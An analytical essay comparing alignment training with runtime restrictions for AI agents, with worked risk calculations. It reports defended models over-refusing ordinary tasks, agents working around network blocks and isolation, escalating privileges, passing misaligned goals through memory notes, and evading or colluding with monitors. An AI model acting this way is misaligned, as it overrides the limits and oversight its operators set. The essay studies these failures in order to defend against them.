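Li and Zhao rightly criticize safety tests, many of which record only whether a model refused a request and whether it should have. Suppose one agent clears the temporary folder with a tool that works only there, and another clears it with a tool that can delete anything on the server. Both complied with a harmless request, so any test that scores only refusals gives both full marks, even though only the first agent kept to the authority the job needed.

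Li and Zhao propose a reference monitor outside the model that would hold the grant and compare each action with it. The monitor would then allow the action, narrow it or refer it to a person. Because the monitor would provide the guarantee, they see this as a reason to remove defences that developers have trained into the model.

Li and Zhao's three conditions don't fully support this claim. A monitor that holds the grant can check restraint, and one that also tracks where instructions came from can check resistance, but a monitor generally can't check competence. For example, the refund for the kettle was within the agent's authority and involved no attacker, yet it wasn't what the shop wanted. By their definition, then, part of an agent's safety has to come from the model.

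### What defence training did to small models

Li and Zhao rely mainly on three earlier papers they helped to write. Two are about defence training, which fine-tunes a model on attacks and harmless prompts so that it learns to reject the attacks.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn when they are trained to resist prompt attacks. They put two harmless questions in one prompt. On general-knowledge questions, undefended Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused the second question 90% of the time but the first only 6%. Attacks in defence datasets often come late in the prompt, and the model had apparently learned to refuse whatever came late. Adding a single word common in attacks could also raise false refusals by up to 50%.

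In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) then tested defended models as agents on 97 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows how often each model began with a valid action and how often it used up its ten steps without finishing.

| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 96.9% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 52.6% | 36.1% |
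| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 14.4% |
| Mistral | None | 97.9% | 49.5% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 23.7% | 85.6% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 53.6% | 99.0% |

When asked to find a quarterly report, Llama 3 with SecAlign replied that it could not access files, although the prompt listed the tools for doing so. The model had not yet read any outside text, so it can't have been reacting to an attack.

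The damage varied more than Li and Zhao's summary suggests. They contrast a timeout rate of 99% with a baseline of 13%, but the 99% is for Mistral, which timed out on 49.5% of tasks without any defence. Llama 3 with StruQ usually failed at the first step but finished about 80% of tasks, so it recovered from most of those failures. Meta SecAlign, a later defence, barely reduced the agent's competence.

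*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* describes a request to delete user 7731, supposedly to demonstrate an account-deletion feature for quality testing. Undefended Llama 3 refused because it had no proof that the deletion was authorised, whereas the version trained with StruQ called the deletion tool. Across all the social-engineering prompts in the test, which disguise a harmful request as something legitimate, the StruQ version carried out 78% of the attacks, compared with 22% for the undefended model.

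The choice of prompts also exaggerates the gap between the two models. Of the 289 attacks in the test, Li and Zhao selected 160 because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied. They acknowledge that the set shows which kinds of failure occur but doesn't measure how well the defences work overall. The result supports one of the two claims they say their position depends on, that safety training can make a model less safe. But it comes from small models and narrow defences, and doesn't show that safety training usually has this effect.

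### Limits that the model has read

Li and Zhao's other main claim is that no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent act safely, because the input doesn't include the grant or the user's intent. As evidence, they cite *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models without added defence training, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

In one part of the test, the model chose a skill (a written set of instructions for a type of job) from a library of 20. It failed if it chose a more powerful skill than the job required or gave no usable answer. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 52.7%. In the other part, the model received one skill's full document, which stated what the skill could and could not do, and chose tools for the job. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%, rising to between 75.0% and 97.8% when a broader tool was also more convenient because it needed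 fewer details, such as folder names.

These results undermine the claim that models exceed their limits because they lack information. The second part stated the limits to the model in plain language, and the model still exceeded them. *FORTIS* concludes that the bottleneck is what models "treat as binding". That supports enforcing limits outside the model, but for a different reason from the one Li and Zhao give.

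Their argument also doesn't show that information missing from the model's output is missing from its input. Nobody can tell from the command `delete_user(7731)` what the user authorised, but the model chooses the command after reading the prompt, which can contain the user's permissions. For example, the administrator can write "delete only from the temporary folder", and Codex lists the folders where its agent may write. Some facts may still be missing, such as who owns a server, but training can change how reliably the model follows the permissions that are written down.

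*FORTIS* also uses a stricter standard than the grant. In the second part, choosing any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counts as excessive, yet an administrator who wants a folder cleared may not mind which tool the agent uses. The models only chose from lists, so no tool ran and nothing was damaged. Li and Zhao report that least-privilege behaviour held from start to finish for under 15% of requests, but this figure counts only exact matches, so choosing too little power also counts as failure. For Claude Opus 4.7, the published estimate is 14.3%. If only excessive choices and missing answers count as failures, the same calculation gives

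(1 − 0.355) × (1 − 0.474) ≈ 34%.

That is still poor, but it is more than twice the published estimate.

Later training seems to have improved restraint. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But the improvement may not extend to every kind of task. OpenAI warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and AISI found that Astra made more unauthorised attacks than Sol in simulated hacking exercises.

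Training has also made some models much more resistant to planted instructions. In Trajectory Labs' tests, Claude models resisted nearly all of them even with auto mode off. This is hard to reconcile with the view that training against attacks teaches models to recognize only surface cues, unless the test's attacks happened to contain those cues.

A lower failure rate is not a guarantee, as Li and Zhao could reply. But a reference monitor guarantees only that actions comply with its written policy, so a developer still has reason to train the model if that policy might be wrong.

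### Harm that a limit cannot judge

Suppose the administrator asks the maintenance agent which directories are safe to delete, then deletes them by hand. The agent recommends `old_exports`, and the company loses its billing records. A limit on the agent's actions wouldn't prevent this, because the agent only gave advice. Li and Zhao accept that training is the right tool when the harm lies in the model's output. The same false belief would then call for restriction if the agent deletes the directory itself, and for training or a second source of information if it only gives advice.

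In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that either mechanism is enough. He argues that an aligned system can cause harm by accident, and that individually safe systems can cause harm together. He also cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no general procedure can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. Other research he cites found that fixed policies either let through attacks that manipulate context or block legitimate requests.

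The proof is a serious problem for a monitor meant to predict harm, but it doesn't affect a file permission. The operating system can enforce the permission reliably because it only has to check whether a path lies inside the temporary folder, which is easy and doesn't require predicting harm.

### Whether limits hold against more capable agents

The usual argument against relying on restrictions is that a capable enough agent will get past them. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's prediction about a confined superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out." Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty is superhuman strategies, meaning plans that people could not have thought of in advance or cannot recognise while an AI carries them out. Designers can't deliberately block a route they haven't imagined, and a reviewer may approve a step whose purpose they don't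 understand.

Reviewers may also be too few or too slow. If a company reviews a random 10% of actions and an agent needs only three actions to escape, the chance that nobody reviews any of them is 0.9³, or about 73%. Reviewing every action afterwards doesn't help if the agent finishes before anyone responds. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and there is no sign that the agent was trying to avoid review.

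Carlsmith still expects restrictions to be valuable for systems that are not yet superintelligent. Making escape harder can change whether even a stronger system considers an attempt worthwhile. He allows that a well-designed environment could in principle hold a superintelligence, but thinks building one would require superhuman help. If that help came from AI systems, people would need a reason to trust them, which would again raise the question of the systems' motives.

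His argument applies most clearly to agents that want to get around their limits. A more skilled agent's honest mistake about `old_exports` is no harder to stop, provided the agent accepts the refusal. But the agent may assume the refusal is a fault and look for another way to delete the directory. An overeager agent may also look for a way around a refusal because it wants to finish the job, as Claude Opus 4.8 eventually did with a network block in *Agent Meltdowns*. More capable agents will find more of these workarounds, so restrictions will increasingly depend on agents accepting a refusal, a disposition that training shapes.

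According to OpenAI's technical report, models being tested with some safeguards switched off got past imperfect isolation and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour involved.

### An aim that waits for permission

A capability restriction can also work as intended but only postpone the harm. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent that can't pursue a bad goal will pass it on to a later agent that can.

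Each run had two sessions. In the first, the prompt gave the agent a misaligned goal, but the agent lacked a tool, a permission or an opportunity to pursue it. The agent could save notes to a memory that later sessions would load. In the second session, a fresh agent with an ordinary prompt received an unrelated task, the saved notes and the means to pursue the first agent's goal.

In one scenario, one agent's prompt led it to see a team's wiki folder as a security risk. Its task was read-only, so it could not delete the folder and wrote a note about it instead. A second agent had permission to delete files because its task was to save code changes. It found the folder, followed the note and deleted the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

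Across 20 scenarios and ten models, the second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal explicitly, in 18% when the prompt described only what the agent valued, and in none when the prompt was ordinary. With the explicit goal, the rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five of the eight longer tests where unrelated notes built up in the memory, the goal remained about as effective after 100 further sessions.

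Two obvious defences helped but did not solve the problem. Across the 156 combinations of scenario and model used to compare them, the rate was 71% without a defence and 34% when another model checked each note before it was saved. The check worked better against plainly harmful goals than against goals that resembled ordinary policy. Removing the memory reduced the rate to 11%. The remaining cases occurred because agents wrote the goal in ordinary files, where later agents found it.

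These figures show that an aim can survive in this way, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. Das and colleagues searched for prompts that would produce the behaviour and built an opportunity for it into every second session. They also created the bad aims with prompts, and aims that a model acquires in training may work differently.

Even so, the study shows a weakness in permissions that change between sessions. The first session's limit stopped the deletion, but the next session granted the missing permission. The second agent had no bad aim of its own. In the wiki scenario it trusted a misleading note, so its action resembles an honest mistake, although a misaligned agent set it up. Das and colleagues suggest checking whether the current task justifies an action at the moment the agent takes it. They also suggest training agents to treat inherited instructions as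 claims to examine, so they recommend both mechanisms for the same failure.

### How far the two overlap

The two mechanisms overlap most on prompt injection and overeager action. In Trajectory Labs' tests, Auto-review made GPT-5.6 Sol much harder to hijack, but the Claude models, running without auto mode, were even harder to hijack. A developer could therefore reduce the same failure through either training or restriction.

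Whether alignment training and runtime restriction can substitute for each other depends largely on where the information needed to avoid the harm is. If a user has told the agent to use only the temporary folder, either mechanism can work, because the agent can follow the instruction and the operating system can enforce it. If every source available to the agent contains the same false information, only a limit that doesn't rely on those sources can work. If the agent has the facts to see that an action or a piece of advice would do harm, but no rule forbids it, only the agent's judgement can prevent the harm.

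Li and Zhao are therefore right that some of the information an agent needs can lie outside the model, but wrong to treat this as true of agent safety in general. In the kettle case, neither the agent nor the monitor had the carrier's missing data. Better motives would not have prevented the refund, and any limit that stopped it would also have blocked refunds the shop owed.

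## How designers combine the two

Neither mechanism would have prevented the kettle refund, but the shop still has to decide how much its agent may refund, which refunds someone should check, and what to leave to the agent's judgement. A designer can make decisions of this kind in the following order:

1. Sort the agent's possible actions by reversibility and reach. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action, and for how long. Reach is how much the action can affect, from a single file to every customer.
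2. Put hard limits on whatever no task needs.
3. Send actions that are right in some cases and harmful in others to a case-by-case check.
4. Leave the remaining choices to the agent's training.
5. Widen the permissions as evidence accumulates that the agent uses them well.

Designers first sort actions by whether anyone could undo a mistake, because they can often tell this in advance, even without knowing how likely the mistake is. They then set hard limits before adding checks, so that a person or a classifier has fewer actions to judge.

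In a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and boundaries set by the user.

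Killing one process is routine, but killing thousands can do serious damage, so designers have to sort actions by scale as well as by type. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (the units in which a cluster of computers runs software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Designers also have to consider combinations of actions, since reading a password file does little harm unless the agent can also send data out. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's argument that a sandbox must isolate both the file system and the network, because a hijacked agent could use either one to escape the limits on the other.

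In another of Anthropic's incidents, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch. But if an agent never needs to create administrators, a company can withhold that permission as part of the second step, so that safety doesn't depend on a classifier detecting the attempt.

### Permissions for the disk-space agent

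The maintenance agent started with a shell and all the administrator's permissions. Under this procedure, it would have its own account with much narrower permissions.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| List directories, sizes and dates | Nothing to undo | None | Allowed |
| Delete files over seven days old in the temporary folder | No | One folder | Allowed |
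| Move a directory to archive storage | Yes, for 90 days | The directory and any program that uses it | Case-by-case check |
| Permanently delete anything else | No | All data on the server | No permission |
| Log in to another department's server | Depends on what the agent does there | That department | No credential |
| Send data outside the company | No | Unlimited | No outside network access |
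| Change permissions, logs, backups or the archive | Not always | The other safeguards | No permission |

The operating system enforces the file limits, so they also cover any script that the agent runs. The archive has to be on other storage, because a holding folder on the same disk would free no space. Moving a directory there requires deleting the original, which the agent's account can't do, so a small separate program carries out each approved move. It copies the directory, confirms that the copy is complete, and only then deletes the original.

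Suppose the agent proposes moving `old_exports`. The check should use information that the agent's belief doesn't depend on, so it searches the settings of the company's running programs for the directory's name. If the search shows that the billing program reads from the directory, the check blocks the move. If the name doesn't appear, the move goes ahead and frees 400 gigabytes before the nightly backup. Three weeks later, somebody looks for the billing records and restores them from the archive, which takes about an hour. A 48-hour delay, like the one Railway applies to deletions, would have ended long before anyone noticed the records were missing.

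If the agent moves twelve directories at once, restoring them one by one could leave programs half working. Bengio and colleagues mention Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which bundle actions so that someone can reverse them together.

The seven-day rule would protect the overnight results that a colleague left in the temporary folder for a week. After that, whether they are deleted depends on the agent's judgement. Training also has to cover which permitted files to delete, when to stop, whether to mention a file that looks valuable, what to tell the administrator afterwards, and what advice to give.

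The company did not train the model and usually can't retrain it, so in practice it carries out the fourth step by choosing a model and writing its instructions. The choice of model matters because cheating rates varied widely in Gray Swan's tests. Bengio and colleagues divide the work on least privilege similarly. They ask agent developers to limit permissions to the current task, the companies that deploy agents to decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms to supply isolated environments.

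### Widening the permissions

Making an action reversible greatly reduces the evidence a company needs before letting an agent act alone. In the earlier calculation, where a correct deletion was worth 10 points and asking was worth 8, the agent had to be wrong less than about 0.2% of the time. Establishing that would take about 1,500 deletions without an error.

Now suppose that wrongly moving a directory to the archive costs 20 points, because someone has to restore it. If e is the agent's error rate, moving without asking is better when

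10(1 − e) − 20e > 8, or e < 2/30, which is about 6.7%.

After 44 moves without a mistake, the company can be 95% sure that the error rate is below 7%. It could then drop the check for similar directories and keep the 90-day archive.

Approvals don't show that the agent was right, because people approve nearly everything. The company should count a move as correct only if nobody needs the directory within the 90 days. The result also applies only to directories like those in the record, so forty-four successful moves of old test data are weak evidence of how well the agent would judge financial records.

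Bengio and colleagues write that autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default" and that evaluation has to continue while an agent is in use. They cite a scheme from Amazon Web Services that automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event. Designers should also reassess an agent's autonomy when they replace its model, because its record comes from the old model.

Some increases in an agent's permissions should be temporary. If a runaway log has filled the disk, the administrator can let the agent clear that one log and withdraw the permission when the task ends. Bengio and colleagues similarly want an agent's permissions to match its current task, with explicit authorisation required for any increase.

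Many users widen permissions with much less care. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. Users most likely wrote them because the approval prompts were annoying, rather than because of anything they had learned about the agent.

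### The chance that both layers fail

An agent does harm through its actions when it attempts something dangerous and the restriction lets the attempt through. If D is a dangerous attempt and M is a miss by the restriction, then

P(harm) = P(D) × P(M | D).

The last term is the chance that the restriction misses an action, given that the agent has attempted a dangerous one. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the restriction misses 11% of dangerous actions, about 11 in every 100,000 actions do harm. Halving either rate halves the harm. Training mainly lowers the rate of dangerous actions, and restriction mainly lowers the miss rate.

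The formula is exact, but designers can easily put the wrong number into it. They may measure how often the agent makes mistakes and how often a check misses planted mistakes, then multiply the two rates. This works only if the check misses the agent's own mistakes at the same rate as planted ones.

Suppose a company has 100,000 directories and its inventory mislabels 1% of them. The agent and the check both use the inventory. On correctly labelled directories, the agent wrongly proposes a deletion 0.1% of the time, and the check misses 5% of these errors. On mislabelled directories, the agent wrongly proposes a deletion half the time, and the check misses 90% of these errors.

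| | Directories | Mistaken proposals | Missed by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 99,000 | 99 | 5 |
| Mislabelled | 1,000 | 500 | 450 |
| Total | 100,000 | 599 | 455 |

If a tester planted a mistaken deletion in each of a random sample of directories, the check would miss 5.85% of them. At that rate, 35 of the agent's 599 mistakes would get past the check and cause losses. The actual number is 455 (76%), 13 times as many, because most of the agent's mistakes occur where the check is weakest.

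In general, if d is the chance of a mistaken proposal for a given directory and m is the chance that the check would miss it, then

average of (d × m) = (average of d) × (average of m) + covariance of d and m.

The covariance is positive when d and m tend to be high for the same directories. Here the product of the averages is 0.035% and the covariance is 0.42%, so the covariance, which simple multiplication leaves out, accounts for nearly all the risk.

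### What a human reviewer adds to the classifier

Anthropic's study with paid testers shows how two real checks overlap, because the people and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of those, leaving about 100 that both missed. They refused only six, so both missed 110. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The published counts don't show why it occurred, but some commands may look harmless to both people and models.

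Adding a human reviewer would therefore cut the misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Even if the errors had been independent, the figure would have fallen only to 9.5%. The gain is small mainly because the testers refused so few dangerous commands of any kind, and overlapping errors removed more than half of the improvement that was still possible.

This estimate assumes that reviewers would behave as the testers did. People who saw only a few selected commands might read them more carefully, since the testers refused more near the start of a session. They might also read less carefully if they knew a classifier had already approved the commands. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is a better use of their attention than rechecking every command, because such changes are rarer and mistakes in them do more harm.

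A second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. For example, monitors that read a model's reasoning and classifiers that read only its actions miss different things. Anthropic describes them as complementary because a model can hide its intentions while taking an action that breaks a rule, or reveal bad intentions while each action looks innocent. In its hacking incidents, each type of monitor would have caught something that the other missed.

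The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends testing safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests make it easier to find the weak component, while combined tests can expose failures that arise even though each component works correctly by itself. In the inventory example, the combined test would also miss the problem unless it included mislabelled directories.

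A misaligned model could also make two layers fail together on purpose. For example, if a copy of the agent's model reviews its actions, the copy might approve harmful ones. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* discusses several precautions, including limiting communication between the two models and planting bad actions to see whether the reviewer flags them. But planted actions measure the reviewer's average performance, and a reviewer that recognised them as tests could flag every one and still approve real harmful actions.

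### How each layer changes the other

The two terms in the formula are not independent dials, because changing one layer can change how well the other works.

Training affects how often dangerous commands get past the restriction, because it affects what an agent does after a refusal. Claude Code stops an agent after three refusals in a row. Suppose an agent rewords the same dangerous command after each refusal, and the classifier has an independent 11% chance of missing each version. The chance that one of the three gets through is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. If the agent accepted the first refusal, the chance would stay at 11%. The classifier would probably treat similar commands alike, so the persistent agent's true chance is likely below 30%, though no lower than 11%.

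Developers can train for this by setting tasks that require a permission the agent lacks. The agent would earn full reward for reporting the block accurately and asking for permission, and none for finding a way around it. If only finished tasks earned reward, training would encourage workarounds. The restriction should also leave the agent something useful to do. In *Agent Meltdowns*, unsafe behaviour was most common when stopping would have left the agent with nothing to deliver. The maintenance agent, for example, can ask to have `old_exports` archived.

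Restrictions can in turn reduce the need for refusal training. An agent with no outside network access doesn't have to treat every request that mentions an upload as a possible theft, and training it to be that suspicious would make it refuse harmless work. Li and Zhao's tests of small models show how much less useful a crude defence can make a model. But a model's developer rarely knows what limits each customer will set. The same model might run in a tight sandbox at one company and with full administrator rights at another, so the developer has to train it for the second case too.

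Safeguards also change how people behave. Anthropic reports that auto mode lets Claude work unattended for longer, and that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests. The autonomous-vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode. More unattended work means more opportunities for a dangerous action, which could offset part of the safety gain. On the commands in the tester study, switching from manual approval to auto mode would cut the miss rate nearly eightfold, from 86.4% to 11.0%, so the switch would make a user worse off only if it led to more than about eight times as many dangerous attempts.

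A 25% increase in pull requests is far smaller than that, though it measures finished work, not the access people grant. Bengio and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often. This suggests that people who grant more autonomy don't necessarily stop paying attention. They also cite a finding in the Claude Mythos Preview system card that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder while giving users reasons to provide less of it.

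Training the agent on a monitor's verdicts is the riskiest way to combine the two mechanisms. Suppose an agent makes 100 dangerous attempts in every 100,000 actions, and the monitor blocks 89 of them. The developer then penalises the agent for each block. Training reduces the attempts the monitor recognises from 89 to 9, but the other 11 remain because the agent is never penalised for them.

| | Before training | After training |
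|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attempts | 100 | 20 |
| Blocked | 89 | 9 |
| Missed | 11 | 11 |
| Miss rate | 11% | 55% |

The agent does as much harm as before, although the 90% fall in blocks makes it look much safer. A developer who multiplied the new number of attempts by the old miss rate would expect about two harmful actions instead of the actual 11. In this example, the agent hasn't learned to deceive anyone. If it also learned to evade the monitor, as Baum warns it may, some of the 89 recognisable attempts would become misses and the harm would increase.

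Developers can guard against this by keeping a second monitor out of training and using it only to measure the agent. The second monitor has to differ enough from the first to catch some of what the first misses.

### Published guidance

The main published documents emphasize different layers. Bengio and colleagues' ten principles for managing agents deal mostly with controls around the model, such as permissions, identities, logs, monitoring and human approval. The researchers describe least privilege as one of the clearest areas of agreement among governments and developers, although it is not yet an enforceable regulation. They cite China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which tells companies not to give agents administrator privileges, and Huawei Cloud, which warns customers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

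They also acknowledge a large gap. Their controls are meant for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and the companion report excludes agents that work as engineered while effectively pursuing misaligned goals. The report covers unintentional mistakes, but a company worried about an agent's goals would need other guidance.

The Frontier Model Forum's report covers both layers and groups protective measures into five types: limiting what a model knows, aligning its behaviour, detecting and stopping misuse, controlling access, and helping the rest of society defend itself. Developers typically combine several of these. The report acknowledges weaknesses in alignment training, which fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo. But it concentrates on severe threats, such as help with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, so it offers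 companies little direct advice on accidents such as an agent deleting the wrong directory.

Microsoft AI published a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The draft concentrates on how the company's own models should behave. Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The code's constraints apply to deployment as well as training (Daws, *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, 2026).

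Microsoft's draft code of conduct forbids its AI models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), an article in THE Journal, adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Runtime restrictions depend on agents having this disposition. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, so nobody knew how well models would follow it.

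The two approaches handle shutdown differently. Microsoft wants models that don't resist it. Bengio and colleagues want shutdown controls to run outside the agent's reasoning, where it can't tamper with them, and want operators to be able to reverse the agent's actions as well as stop them. An agent that accepts shutdown is easier to stop if the control has a flaw, and a well-built control still works if training has failed. Neither approach would undo a deletion unless someone had arranged a backup or archive beforehand.

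### How much to rely on each layer

Specialists disagree about how far one layer can replace the other. Li and Zhao would remove the model's trained defences and rely on a monitor outside it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that models with stronger alignment "might need fewer access restrictions".

Part of the disagreement is about how much work restrictions take. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A company with one maintenance agent and a short list of tasks can write tight permissions in an afternoon. A programmer who asks for something different every hour can't specify permissions that easily, and so has more reason to rely on a classifier and on the model's training.

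Carlsmith favours limits for today's systems, but he thinks that by the time developers build full superintelligence, they will probably also need a mature science of controlling its motivations. Developers can limit a system's skills only up to a point, since a system that is far better than people at every cognitive task by definition has the skills that make it dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum's suggestion is reasonable when training has reduced the specific failure that a restriction was meant to stop. It is risky when a company looks only at the total number of dangerous attempts. Suppose an agent makes 80 overeager attempts and 20 honest mistakes in every 100,000 actions, and a restriction misses 11% of each, so 11 do harm. A new model makes 90% fewer overeager attempts and 25% fewer honest mistakes, which leaves 8 and 15. The company sees that dangerous attempts have fallen from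 100 to 23 and removes the restriction. All 23 now do harm, about twice as many as before, and most of them are honest mistakes.
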